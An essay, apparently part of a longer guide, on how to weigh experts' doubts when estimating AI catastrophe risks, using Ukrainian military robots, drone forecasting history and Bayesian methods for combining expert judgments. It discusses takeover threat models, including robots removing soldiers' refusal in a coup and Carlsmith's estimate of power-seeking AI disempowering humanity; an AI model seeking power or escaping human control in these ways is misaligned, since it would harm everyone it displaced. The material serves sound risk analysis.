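In Ukraine, machines already do a substantial amount of military supply work. Ground robots carried out 2,931 missions in November 2025, according to Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) counts 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and more than 25,000 in August, so the monthly number doubled about every four months over that period. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites a colonel who said that robots handle 70% of front-line supply in one brigade. The government wants robots to handle all front-line supply, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine wants robots doing 100% of frontline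 logistics* (2026).

Few of these robots fight. Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 of them, says that only "a very small number" have combat roles (Rozouvan 2026, *Ukraine's Tencore says UGVs used in “small numbers” in combat roles*). But Ukraine carried out its first documented assault by robots alone in December 2024, according to the Lowy Institute's *Drone wall robot shield*, and one robot with a machine gun reportedly held a position for about 45 days.

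These figures weaken the logistician's objection at the front, where supply work is most dangerous, but much less farther back, where people still load the robots, repair them and make their ammunition. One Ukrainian unit's robot made 18 trips in a month and was moving for 88.5 hours, or about an eighth of the time. Anyone who commands a robot army also has to keep a large human workforce obedient until machines do the depot and factory work too, and when that happens depends on how fast AI-run industry could grow.

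Resupply matters less if the takeover is a coup than if it is a conquest. An army fighting its way across a continent needs fresh supplies for months or years. People who seize a capital may need them for only a few days, and the government's own depots are already full. The usual obstacle for plotters has been that soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991 hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union, but elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. Autonomous weapons would remove that obstacle unless somebody had designed them to refuse unlawful orders.

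A logistician's doubts should therefore carry a lot of weight when the scenario is an AI conquering the world with robots in the next few years, but very little when it is a coup in one country. For a coup, it makes more sense to ask people who study past coups and people who secure military computers. Whoever took control of one country would still face other countries' nuclear weapons, so taking over the world by force would also require overcoming deterrence.

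### What people expected of drones before 2022

The war in Ukraine is also a test of military judgment, because officers and analysts had argued about drones before Russia's full-scale invasion. General Kenneth McKenzie commanded American forces in the Middle East, who were already facing small drones. In 2021 he told Congress that these drones were the most concerning tactical development since the improvised bombs of the Iraq war.

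Scholars were often more doubtful. In a spring 2022 article in International Security, Antonio Calcara and four colleagues studied drone use in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh. They found that drones were vulnerable to air defences and jamming and needed support from other forces, and concluded that drones had not revolutionised war. Many analysts also expected Russia to shoot down Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktar drones quickly.

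They were right that drones were vulnerable. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, estimated that Ukraine lost about 90% of the drones it used between February and July 2022, and that a small quadcopter lasted about three flights on average. The Bayraktars destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks but did much less once Russia organised its air defences.

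But by early 2025, RUSI attributed 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to small battlefield drones. Many of these were first-person-view drones, which an operator flies into the target while watching through the drone's camera. Between 60% and 80% of first-person-view drones still failed to reach their target, and most of those that hit an armoured vehicle didn't destroy it.

Small drones mattered because they were cheap. Suppose a drone costs $500, reaches its target 30% of the time and destroys an armoured vehicle in 40% of hits. It succeeds in 12% of attempts, so destroying each vehicle takes about $4,200 worth of drones, while a tank costs millions. The sceptics had mostly studied larger drones, whose owners couldn't afford to lose nine in ten. Vannevar Bush made a similar mistake about missiles when he assumed that atomic bombs would stay heavy and scarce.

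The doubters were good at predicting what an enemy could do to drones. Russia and Ukraine both jammed them on a vast scale, and RUSI found that drones worked best in combination with artillery. The doubters' predictions were poor about what would happen once factories could make millions of cheap drones. McKenzie came closer, perhaps because he was looking at drones that anyone could buy in a shop.

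Doubts about supply also turned out to be well founded. In November 2021 Alex Vershinin, an American army officer who worked on war simulations, counted Russia's military trucks and concluded on the website War on the Rocks that its army couldn't supply an offensive more than about 90 miles from its depots. Three months later Russian columns north of Kyiv ran short of fuel and food, some of them within 90 miles of their depots. Senior American officials, by contrast, reportedly thought Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. It's easy to pick out a correct forecast in hindsight, but Vershinin based his on a count of trucks, and readers could have checked his reasoning at the time.

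### How far to trust military judgment

Officers get good feedback on some parts of their work and none on others. Navies follow one another's submarines in peacetime, so a sonar operator finds out fairly often whether she was right. Supply officers find out within days whether the fuel arrived. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on nuclear war. Horowitz notes that engineers would have to train a missile-warning AI on simulated attacks because so few real ones have occurred, and human strategists lack real cases to learn from too.

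Secrecy makes military experts' judgment harder to check. People who know how well the American navy can track Chinese submarines can't publish it, so published estimates may come from people who don't know. Winter-Levy says the navy's Cold War tracking was better than people commonly acknowledge, which suggests that a public consensus that submarines can't be tracked could be wrong for years without outsiders noticing. Secret decoys and quieter engines could also make submarines harder to track than the public believes. Secrecy affects arguments from ocean physics least, because any oceanographer can check them.

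Armed services also want to protect their weapons programs. New missile submarines have been the US Navy's top shipbuilding priority since 2013, so a naval officer who calls them undetectable has an interest in being believed. Such interests can also make officers too enthusiastic about a technology. In 1996 General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the US Air Force, predicted that by 2025 it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the earth's surface. Nobody has disclosed anything close to that ability. Horowitz describes how armed forces often trust a technology too much when it is new, then too little after it has improved, so it helps to ask an officer which version of a system she has used.

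Military experts' doubts deserve the most weight when they concern whether supplies will arrive, whether many units can act simultaneously without practice, or how an enemy would respond. They deserve much less when they concern how soon a technology will improve or how cheap it will become. Past forecasts on those questions were also less accurate for weapons than for computers. Many military forecasts combine both kinds of claim. When Stefanick writes that missile submarines should remain reliable for "the next 20 years and beyond", his account of how sound travels in the sea is expert evidence, but the number of years depends on an assumption about the pace of research. A reader who thinks AI could do 20 years of research in five should still accept his physics and ask him how quickly navies could respond.

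## Combining the experts' judgments into one probability

A reader who has questioned a virologist, a production engineer and a strategist will have doubts of different strengths about different steps of a scenario. Combining them into one probability takes only simple arithmetic, but a careless reader can get a probability that is too low by a factor of ten or more.

### How much a "no" counts for

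Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance to the claim that some step is feasible, and then the experts in that field tell her it can't be done. How far she should move depends on how often such experts say no to steps that are feasible, and how often to steps that aren't. Say they do so 40% and 95% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.) The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

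$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{experts say no} \mid \text{feasible})}{P(\text{experts say no} \mid \text{not feasible})}$$

Her prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. Multiplying them gives odds of 0.18, which is a probability of about 15%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such steps, 300 would be feasible, and the experts would wrongly reject 120 of them. They would rightly reject 665 of the other 700. So 120 of their 785 rejections, or 15%, would be mistakes.

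A step that experts reject is 85% likely to be infeasible. A reader who ignored the 30% might put the figure at 95%, because experts reject 95% of infeasible steps. *Common mistakes in conditional logic*, a set of course notes, calls this kind of error the base-rate fallacy.

An expert's "yes" can move the estimate much further than a "no", because someone who doubts nearly everything gives little information by doubting a particular step. On the same figures, the experts would say yes to 60% of feasible steps and 5% of infeasible ones, a ratio of 12, so a "yes" should move the reader from 30% to 84%.

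Different kinds of objection deserve different ratios. The rates in this table are also invented.

| What the "no" rests on | How often such experts reject feasible steps | How often they reject infeasible steps | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical limit, with a calculation and a wide safety margin | 5% | 90% | 2% |
| Practical difficulty in the expert's own field | 40% | 95% | 15% |
| A guess that AI won't be able to help | 80% | 95% | 27% |

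Nobody has measured the real rates, because nobody has compiled a fair list of experts' past dismissals, so a reader should try several values. If experts reject somewhere between 20% and 60% of feasible steps, the 15% estimate could be anything from 8% to 21%. The 30% also has to be her estimate from before she knew the experts' opinion. If she chose it partly because she had heard that biologists were sceptical, she would be counting their doubt twice.

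### Two panels with the same training

Suppose a second panel, trained in the same laboratories as the first, also says no. If the reader multiplies by 0.42 again, her estimate falls from 15% to 7%. That would be right only if the two panels' mistakes were independent.

An independent second panel would reject 40% of the 120 feasible steps that the first panel wrongly rejected, or 48. But people with the same training probably overlooked the same method for the same reason, so they might reject 108 of the 120. They might also reject 98% of the 665 infeasible steps that the first panel rejected, or 652. Both panels would then have rejected 760 steps, of which 108, or 14%, are feasible. The second panel therefore lowers the estimated probability that a rejected step is feasible by one percentage point, from 15% to 14%.

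Before multiplying again, a reader should ask whether the second group worked from different evidence. Two virologists who remember the same difficult procedure provide little more evidence than one would. The evidence is much more independent when one source is an interviewer who studied Soviet weapons factories and the other is a team that read beginners' laboratory notebooks.

Experts may be more independent than this suggests. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) cites work on older expert panels which found that very few experts had strongly correlated errors. But those experts were estimating quantities in their own fields. Shared errors are more likely when a whole profession guesses about AI. For example, most of the biologists and forecasters surveyed in 2025 expected AI to match top virologists years later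 than it did.

When the members of a group know different things, their combined forecast can justifiably be more confident than any of them would make alone. *Better forecasting* describes a technique called *extremising*, which moves a group's forecast of 30% down to 15%, or one of 70% up to 85%. This is meant to approximate what the members would believe if they shared all their information. If they all have the same information, extremising makes the same mistake as counting one panel twice.

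### Keeping the expert's forecast and replacing the guess about AI

Conditional forecasts let a reader keep what an expert knows about her field and replace her guess about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Suppose a reader gives that ability an invented 20% chance. Her estimate is then

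$$0.2 \times 1.5\% + 0.8 \times 0.3\% = 0.54\%$$

Once she knows that the ability exists, its probability is 100% and the estimate becomes 1.5%.

This calculation treats 0.3% as the risk if AI lacks the ability. But the experts gave 0.3% as their overall estimate, so it already accounts for whatever chance they saw of AI gaining the ability by 2028. If they put that chance at 5%, their estimate without the ability would be about 0.24%, and the combined probability would be 0.49%. The difference is small because they expected the ability to arrive later. Both of the experts' figures are also medians, and a group's medians may not be consistent with each other as one person's answers would be.

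A more serious assumption is that the ability matters as much as the experts expected. AI already has this ability, yet the median forecast in the institute's next survey was no higher. A reader who thinks those forecasters hadn't heard that AI has it should use 1.5%. If she thinks the test matters less than people expected, she needs a condition closer to laboratory work.

After the Active Site trial, forecasters in the later survey put the risk at 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI, and to 1.3% if it found that 50% did. A reader who gave the first result a 25% chance and the second a 10% chance, and kept the risk at 0.2% otherwise, would arrive at about 0.4%.

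Evidence that AI has one ability is usually evidence about its other abilities too. If AI reaches a milestone five years early, it has probably made fast progress in other areas as well, so an expert who imagined only the milestone will have set her conditional forecast too low.

### Multiplying steps and adding routes

If a pathway needs steps A, B and C, its probability is

$$P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B)$$

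Experts have to estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. This matters a lot in AI scenarios, because an AI that gets attackers through one step will probably help them with the next.

Suppose four specialists each judge a different step. Each thinks there is a 20% chance that AI has some broad scientific ability, and gives her step a 60% chance of happening if it does and 10% if it doesn't, which comes to 20% overall. Multiplying their four answers gives 0.16%, but that treats the steps as independent, when all four depend on whether the same AI has the ability.

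| | AI has the ability | AI lacks the ability | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case | 20% | 80% | |
| Chance that one step succeeds | 60% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance that all four succeed | 13% | 0.01% | 2.6% |

The careless answer is 16 times too low, even though every specialist was right about her own step. It is better to ask them all to assume the same AI, multiply the probabilities of the steps within each case, and account for the probability of that AI at the end.

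The probability of reaching a result by at least one of two routes is the sum of their probabilities minus the overlap. If a group could grow a virus in 15% of cases, steal one in 5%, and do both in 2%, it could get one in 18%. A plan to steal a sample and grow more of it belongs to both routes, so just adding the two figures would count it twice.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps nearly always produces a small number, so some people distrust the method. Yudkowsky named this problem the *multiple-stage fallacy* in 2016. His main example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six steps Trump needed to complete and given each a 50% chance. After Trump completed the first four, the two remaining steps at 50% each implied a 25% chance of winning, but his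 chance on prediction markets was 74%.

Yudkowsky thought three errors usually make estimates like this too low. First, when people estimate the probability of a later step, they don't update enough on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. A candidate who has survived four unlikely stages is probably much stronger than the forecaster believed, so the forecaster should give the last two stages higher probabilities. Second, people leave out other routes to the result. Third, they tend to give each step a middling probability, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more steps. For example, ten steps at 70% each give a combined probability of less than 3%.

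Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had used many steps to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, that he knew of only one likely route, and that he would like to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. In his post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), he describes Yudkowsky's list as a way to get a forecast wrong, which is fairer than calling it a fallacy. Other readers objected that the name lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. One of them, who had forecast for a team called the Good Judgment Project, recalled that its top forecasters reasoned in stages all the time.

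There isn't much research on whether dividing a question into parts makes forecasts more accurate. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* reports that a first look found nothing worthwhile from after 2006. A commenter replied that bookmakers can hardly set odds on a World Cup without working through the matches. But bookmakers also get results every week and can use them to correct their methods.

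*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is an extreme example of this method. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated the chance that AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, and got 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. The steps included inventing the algorithms (60%), getting the cost of running the AI below $25 an hour (16%), making cheap and capable robots (60%), building enough chip factories and power stations (46%), and avoiding a war that derails progress (70%). They admit that any framework with ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". But they say they avoided the usual errors by keeping the steps general enough to cover many routes and by adjusting several estimates to fit a world in which the earlier steps had happened. For example, they assumed that such a world would build chip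 factories far faster than ours does, but would also be more likely to have a war.

Two of the steps show why this is hard. AI might become cheap to run because it needs little computing, in which case the world would also need fewer chip factories. The estimate for the factories should therefore be noticeably higher if it assumes the 16% step has succeeded. Judging whether 46% is high enough requires knowledge of semiconductors. Sanders knows them well, since he did a doctorate on them and has advised chip companies. Neither author has a similar background in robotics or war.

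Most of the pessimism comes from doubts about cost, robots, factories and politics. Even if we treat the two software steps (the algorithms and a way for AI to learn faster than people) as certain, the result rises only to 1.7%. But causing a plague doesn't require cheap AI labour, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that cost is irrelevant to scenarios in which a superintelligent AI kills everyone with a single attack. Their 0.4% is therefore not an upper limit on the chance of catastrophe.

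Joseph Carlsmith answered the charge in advance. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he used six steps to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070:

$$65\% \times 80\% \times 40\% \times 65\% \times 40\% \times 95\% \approx 5\%$$

He has since raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He accepts that people may treat steps as less connected than they are. He also accepts that the conclusion could be true even if some steps are false, which makes the product a lower bound. But he points out that an argument with very few steps can obscure how many things have to go wrong. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three steps and again got about 5%, though he doubted that this removed much bias, since he was used to thinking in six steps. When he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about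 1% to about 40%.

Carlsmith's first step is the chance that people will be able to build such systems. He puts it at 65% and invites readers to substitute their own forecast. A reader who put it at 90% would get a total of about 7%. Most of the physical doubts belong in his fifth step, the 40% chance that AI systems that had done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower everyone. If roboticists and military officers persuaded a reader to halve that figure, the total would also halve.

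Dividing a scenario into parts can also make it look too likely. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Max Harms, who works on AI safety, gives the example of someone who assigns humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years because 99% sounds safe. This implies a 63% chance of extinction. Harms was answering a blogger who had listed five ways in which disaster might not happen and arrived at a 2.6% risk. The blogger said that he had conditioned each step on the failure of the others, and that people also err by not multiplying enough. Harms replied that claiming to have conditioned the steps doesn't mean the blogger had done it well, and that the list left out routes to disaster such as people using AI to kill.

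Multiplying the steps' probabilities is valid, so the criticism holds only when someone can point to a step whose probability wasn't properly conditioned on the earlier steps, or to a route to catastrophe that the estimate leaves out. The easiest test is to estimate the same scenario again with half as many steps. If the answer changes a lot, at least one of the two estimates is wrong.

### Averaging experts or testing them

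When several experts disagree about one step, the simplest method is to give their judgments equal weight. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology devised an alternative in the 1980s, which Colson and Cooke's *Expert Elicitation* describes. Experts answer the question of interest along with test questions from their field whose true answers are known or soon will be. The analyst then gives more weight to the experts who did well on the test questions.

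Experts don't give a single number. For each quantity they state a value they are 95% sure it exceeds, a middle value, and one they are 95% sure it doesn't exceed. Someone with good judgment should find the truth outside her range about one time in ten. As Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, explain, each expert gets two scores. One is for *statistical accuracy*, or how well the true answers match her stated probabilities, and the other is for *informativeness*, which rewards narrow ranges. Multiplying the two gives her weight:

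$$\text{weight} \propto \text{statistical accuracy} \times \text{informativeness}$$

An expert whose ranges are so wide that they can't be wrong therefore gains little, and so does one with narrow ranges that miss.

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. They used 80% of each study's questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to compare the weighted combination with an equally weighted one. The weighted combination scored better in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of that would be less than one in five million. To check whether good scores were just luck, they shuffled answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. If luck explained the differences between experts, the real panel's average accuracy should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three studies. It did so in 20, so some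 experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

Cooke's method cut the typical error by about 39% compared with averaging the experts' middle values. (The paper reports a 65% reduction, but its figures show that the simple average's errors were 1.65 times as large as those of Cooke's method.) Most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and combining the whole distributions, which cut the error by about 32% even with equal weights. Weighting the experts reduced the remaining error by roughly another 12%. It also made the combined ranges narrower but slightly less accurate, which a reader worried about rare disasters might not want.

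Cooke has a stake in the result. Hemming and colleagues tried the method in their own case study and concluded that nobody can guarantee in advance that it will help, and that decision-makers must judge whether it is worth the effort. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, analysts weighted 20 experts using different sets of 13 test questions. Eight experts received weight from at least one set, and for seven of them it ranged from none of the total weight to all of it, depending on the set.

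For AI scenarios, the hard part is finding test questions. A good test would include questions for virologists about what share of beginners finished each task in a trial they hadn't read about, and questions for engineers about how long particular factories took to reach full output. Neither set would show who predicts AI well. The Active Site trial has only a handful of results, and 17 virologists' forecasts of them don't justify ignoring virologists.

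Most readers will have to weight the experts equally, but they can still avoid the common mistake of averaging the ends of the experts' ranges. If one expert thinks a quantity lies between 0 and 1 and another thinks it lies between 10 and 11, this gives 5 to 6, which neither believes. The reader should instead give each range half the probability. The same applies to the chance of a catastrophe. If three experts say 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%, the median is 0.1% but the average is 3.4%. The average is right if each expert might have understood something the others missed, but the median is safer if one may have answered carelessly. A gap that large is a good reason to ask the third expert what she knows.

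### How much of one's own view to keep

In his 2017 essay "In defence of epistemic modesty", Gregory Lewis, who worked on catastrophic biological risks, argued that a reader who still disagrees with the experts should give her own view almost no weight. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is just as good at identifying trees, is 40% sure. A stranger who knew only this would say 60%, and Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should too. If Beatrice moves the answer towards 40%, she counts her own opinion twice, because the average already includes it. Lewis compares a layperson beside real experts to someone holding a sundial next to an atomic clock, who shouldn't average the two readings. A reader who thinks the experts are biased still has to show that she is less biased.

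Yudkowsky took the other side in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book from the same year. Its first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, describes modesty as the belief that you can't expect to do what others haven't, since you may be deluding yourself. He prefers to ask whether anyone had an incentive to find the answer. Stock prices are hard to beat because anyone who spots an error can profit from it, but many useful ideas earn nothing for the people who could test them. Readers disagreed about how much his examples prove. One, commenting on the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, discusses his use of an imported drug, Nizoral, against the yeast Candida, but doesn't count the case heavily against doctors, who often treat the most likely cause first and rely on patients to come back if that fails. Anyone who knows what hasn't worked therefore has a large advantage. Another, commenting on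 the last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, took the lesson to be that general rules about how far to trust experts do more harm than good, and added that this seemed fairly obvious.

The two positions are closer on AI scenarios than they sound. Lewis admits that modesty gives no easy answer when it isn't clear who the experts are. In his example, someone in the early 1940s wondering about vastly more powerful bombs could have asked either explosives experts or nuclear physicists. Admiral Leahy got that choice wrong. For such cases, Lewis suggests deferring to experts on each consideration and using your own judgment about how the considerations fit together. That suits a scenario that crosses several fields, because a virologist knows better than the reader how often cultures fail, but no profession specialises in combining that fact with a forecast about AI.

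Yudkowsky's question about incentives helps show where outsiders might notice something new. Navies have spent decades and a lot of money looking for submarines, so an amateur who thinks he has found an easy method is probably wrong. But until a few years ago, hardly anyone had a reason to test what beginners with chatbots could do in a laboratory. When Active Site tested this, the results surprised most forecasters of every kind.

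A reader who defers to the experts should say so when she passes on her estimate. In *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, Daoust defends modesty in groups such as juries, but notes that these groups work because their members keep their own standards. If everyone reports the group's average, nobody adds information, and anyone who pools their answers will count the same experts several times. Lewis recommends keeping two figures, one for what the evidence suggests to you and one for what you believe after considering other people's views.

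### When a small probability is enough to act

The estimate of 0.54% covers a single year. If the risk stayed the same for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 5%. Since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, an annual probability of 0.54% means at least 540 deaths a year on average. Safeguards that halved the risk would save at least 270 of those lives. A government that spends up to $10 million to save a life could justify spending $2.7 billion a year on them.

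If a sceptical biologist persuaded the reader that the true figure is 0.1%, safeguards would save 50 lives a year on average, and the government could still justify spending $500 million. A DNA-screening programme that cost $100 million and halved the risk would be worth having on either estimate, so the government would need to settle the disagreement only before deciding on something more expensive, such as a $1 billion programme.

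This reasoning has limits, because anyone can justify any expense by multiplying a made-up probability by a large enough number of deaths. A probability should guide spending only if people who know the individual steps have examined them. Precautions also have drawbacks. Restrictions on virus research, for instance, may delay a vaccine, and the same money might prevent more deaths if it were spent on malaria.

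### A checklist

1. State the harm, the date and the chain of steps. List the alternative routes under each step.
2. Write down your own probability for each step before you look up the experts' views.
3. For each doubt, note which step it concerns and whether the deciding fact lies in the expert's own field.
4. Ask whether the objection would stand if AI could do some specific thing. If it would, ask how large the margin of safety is. If it wouldn't, ask for one probability with that ability and one without.
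5. Choose a likelihood ratio for each "no", then see what happens with a higher and a lower one.
6. Treat experts with the same training and the same evidence as little more than one witness.
7. Ask for ranges as well as best guesses. Use equal weights unless the experts have answered test questions of the same kind.
8. Assume the same AI at every step, multiply, and only then bring in the chance of that AI.
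9. Add the other routes without double counting, and leave something for routes that nobody has thought of.
10. Repeat the estimate with half as many steps.
11. Write the answer as a range with today's date on it, and check whether your decision would be different at either end.

Reopen the estimate if:

- AI gains an ability that one of the objections assumed it would lack
- a trial or a real event measures a step that people had only guessed at
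- somebody finds a method where the experts knew of none
- something that an expert assumed would stay scarce or expensive becomes several times cheaper
- an expert whose view you relied on changes her mind
- a government or company adds a safeguard or drops one
- a predicted date passes and nothing has happened, which may mean that the danger will come later, not that it has gone
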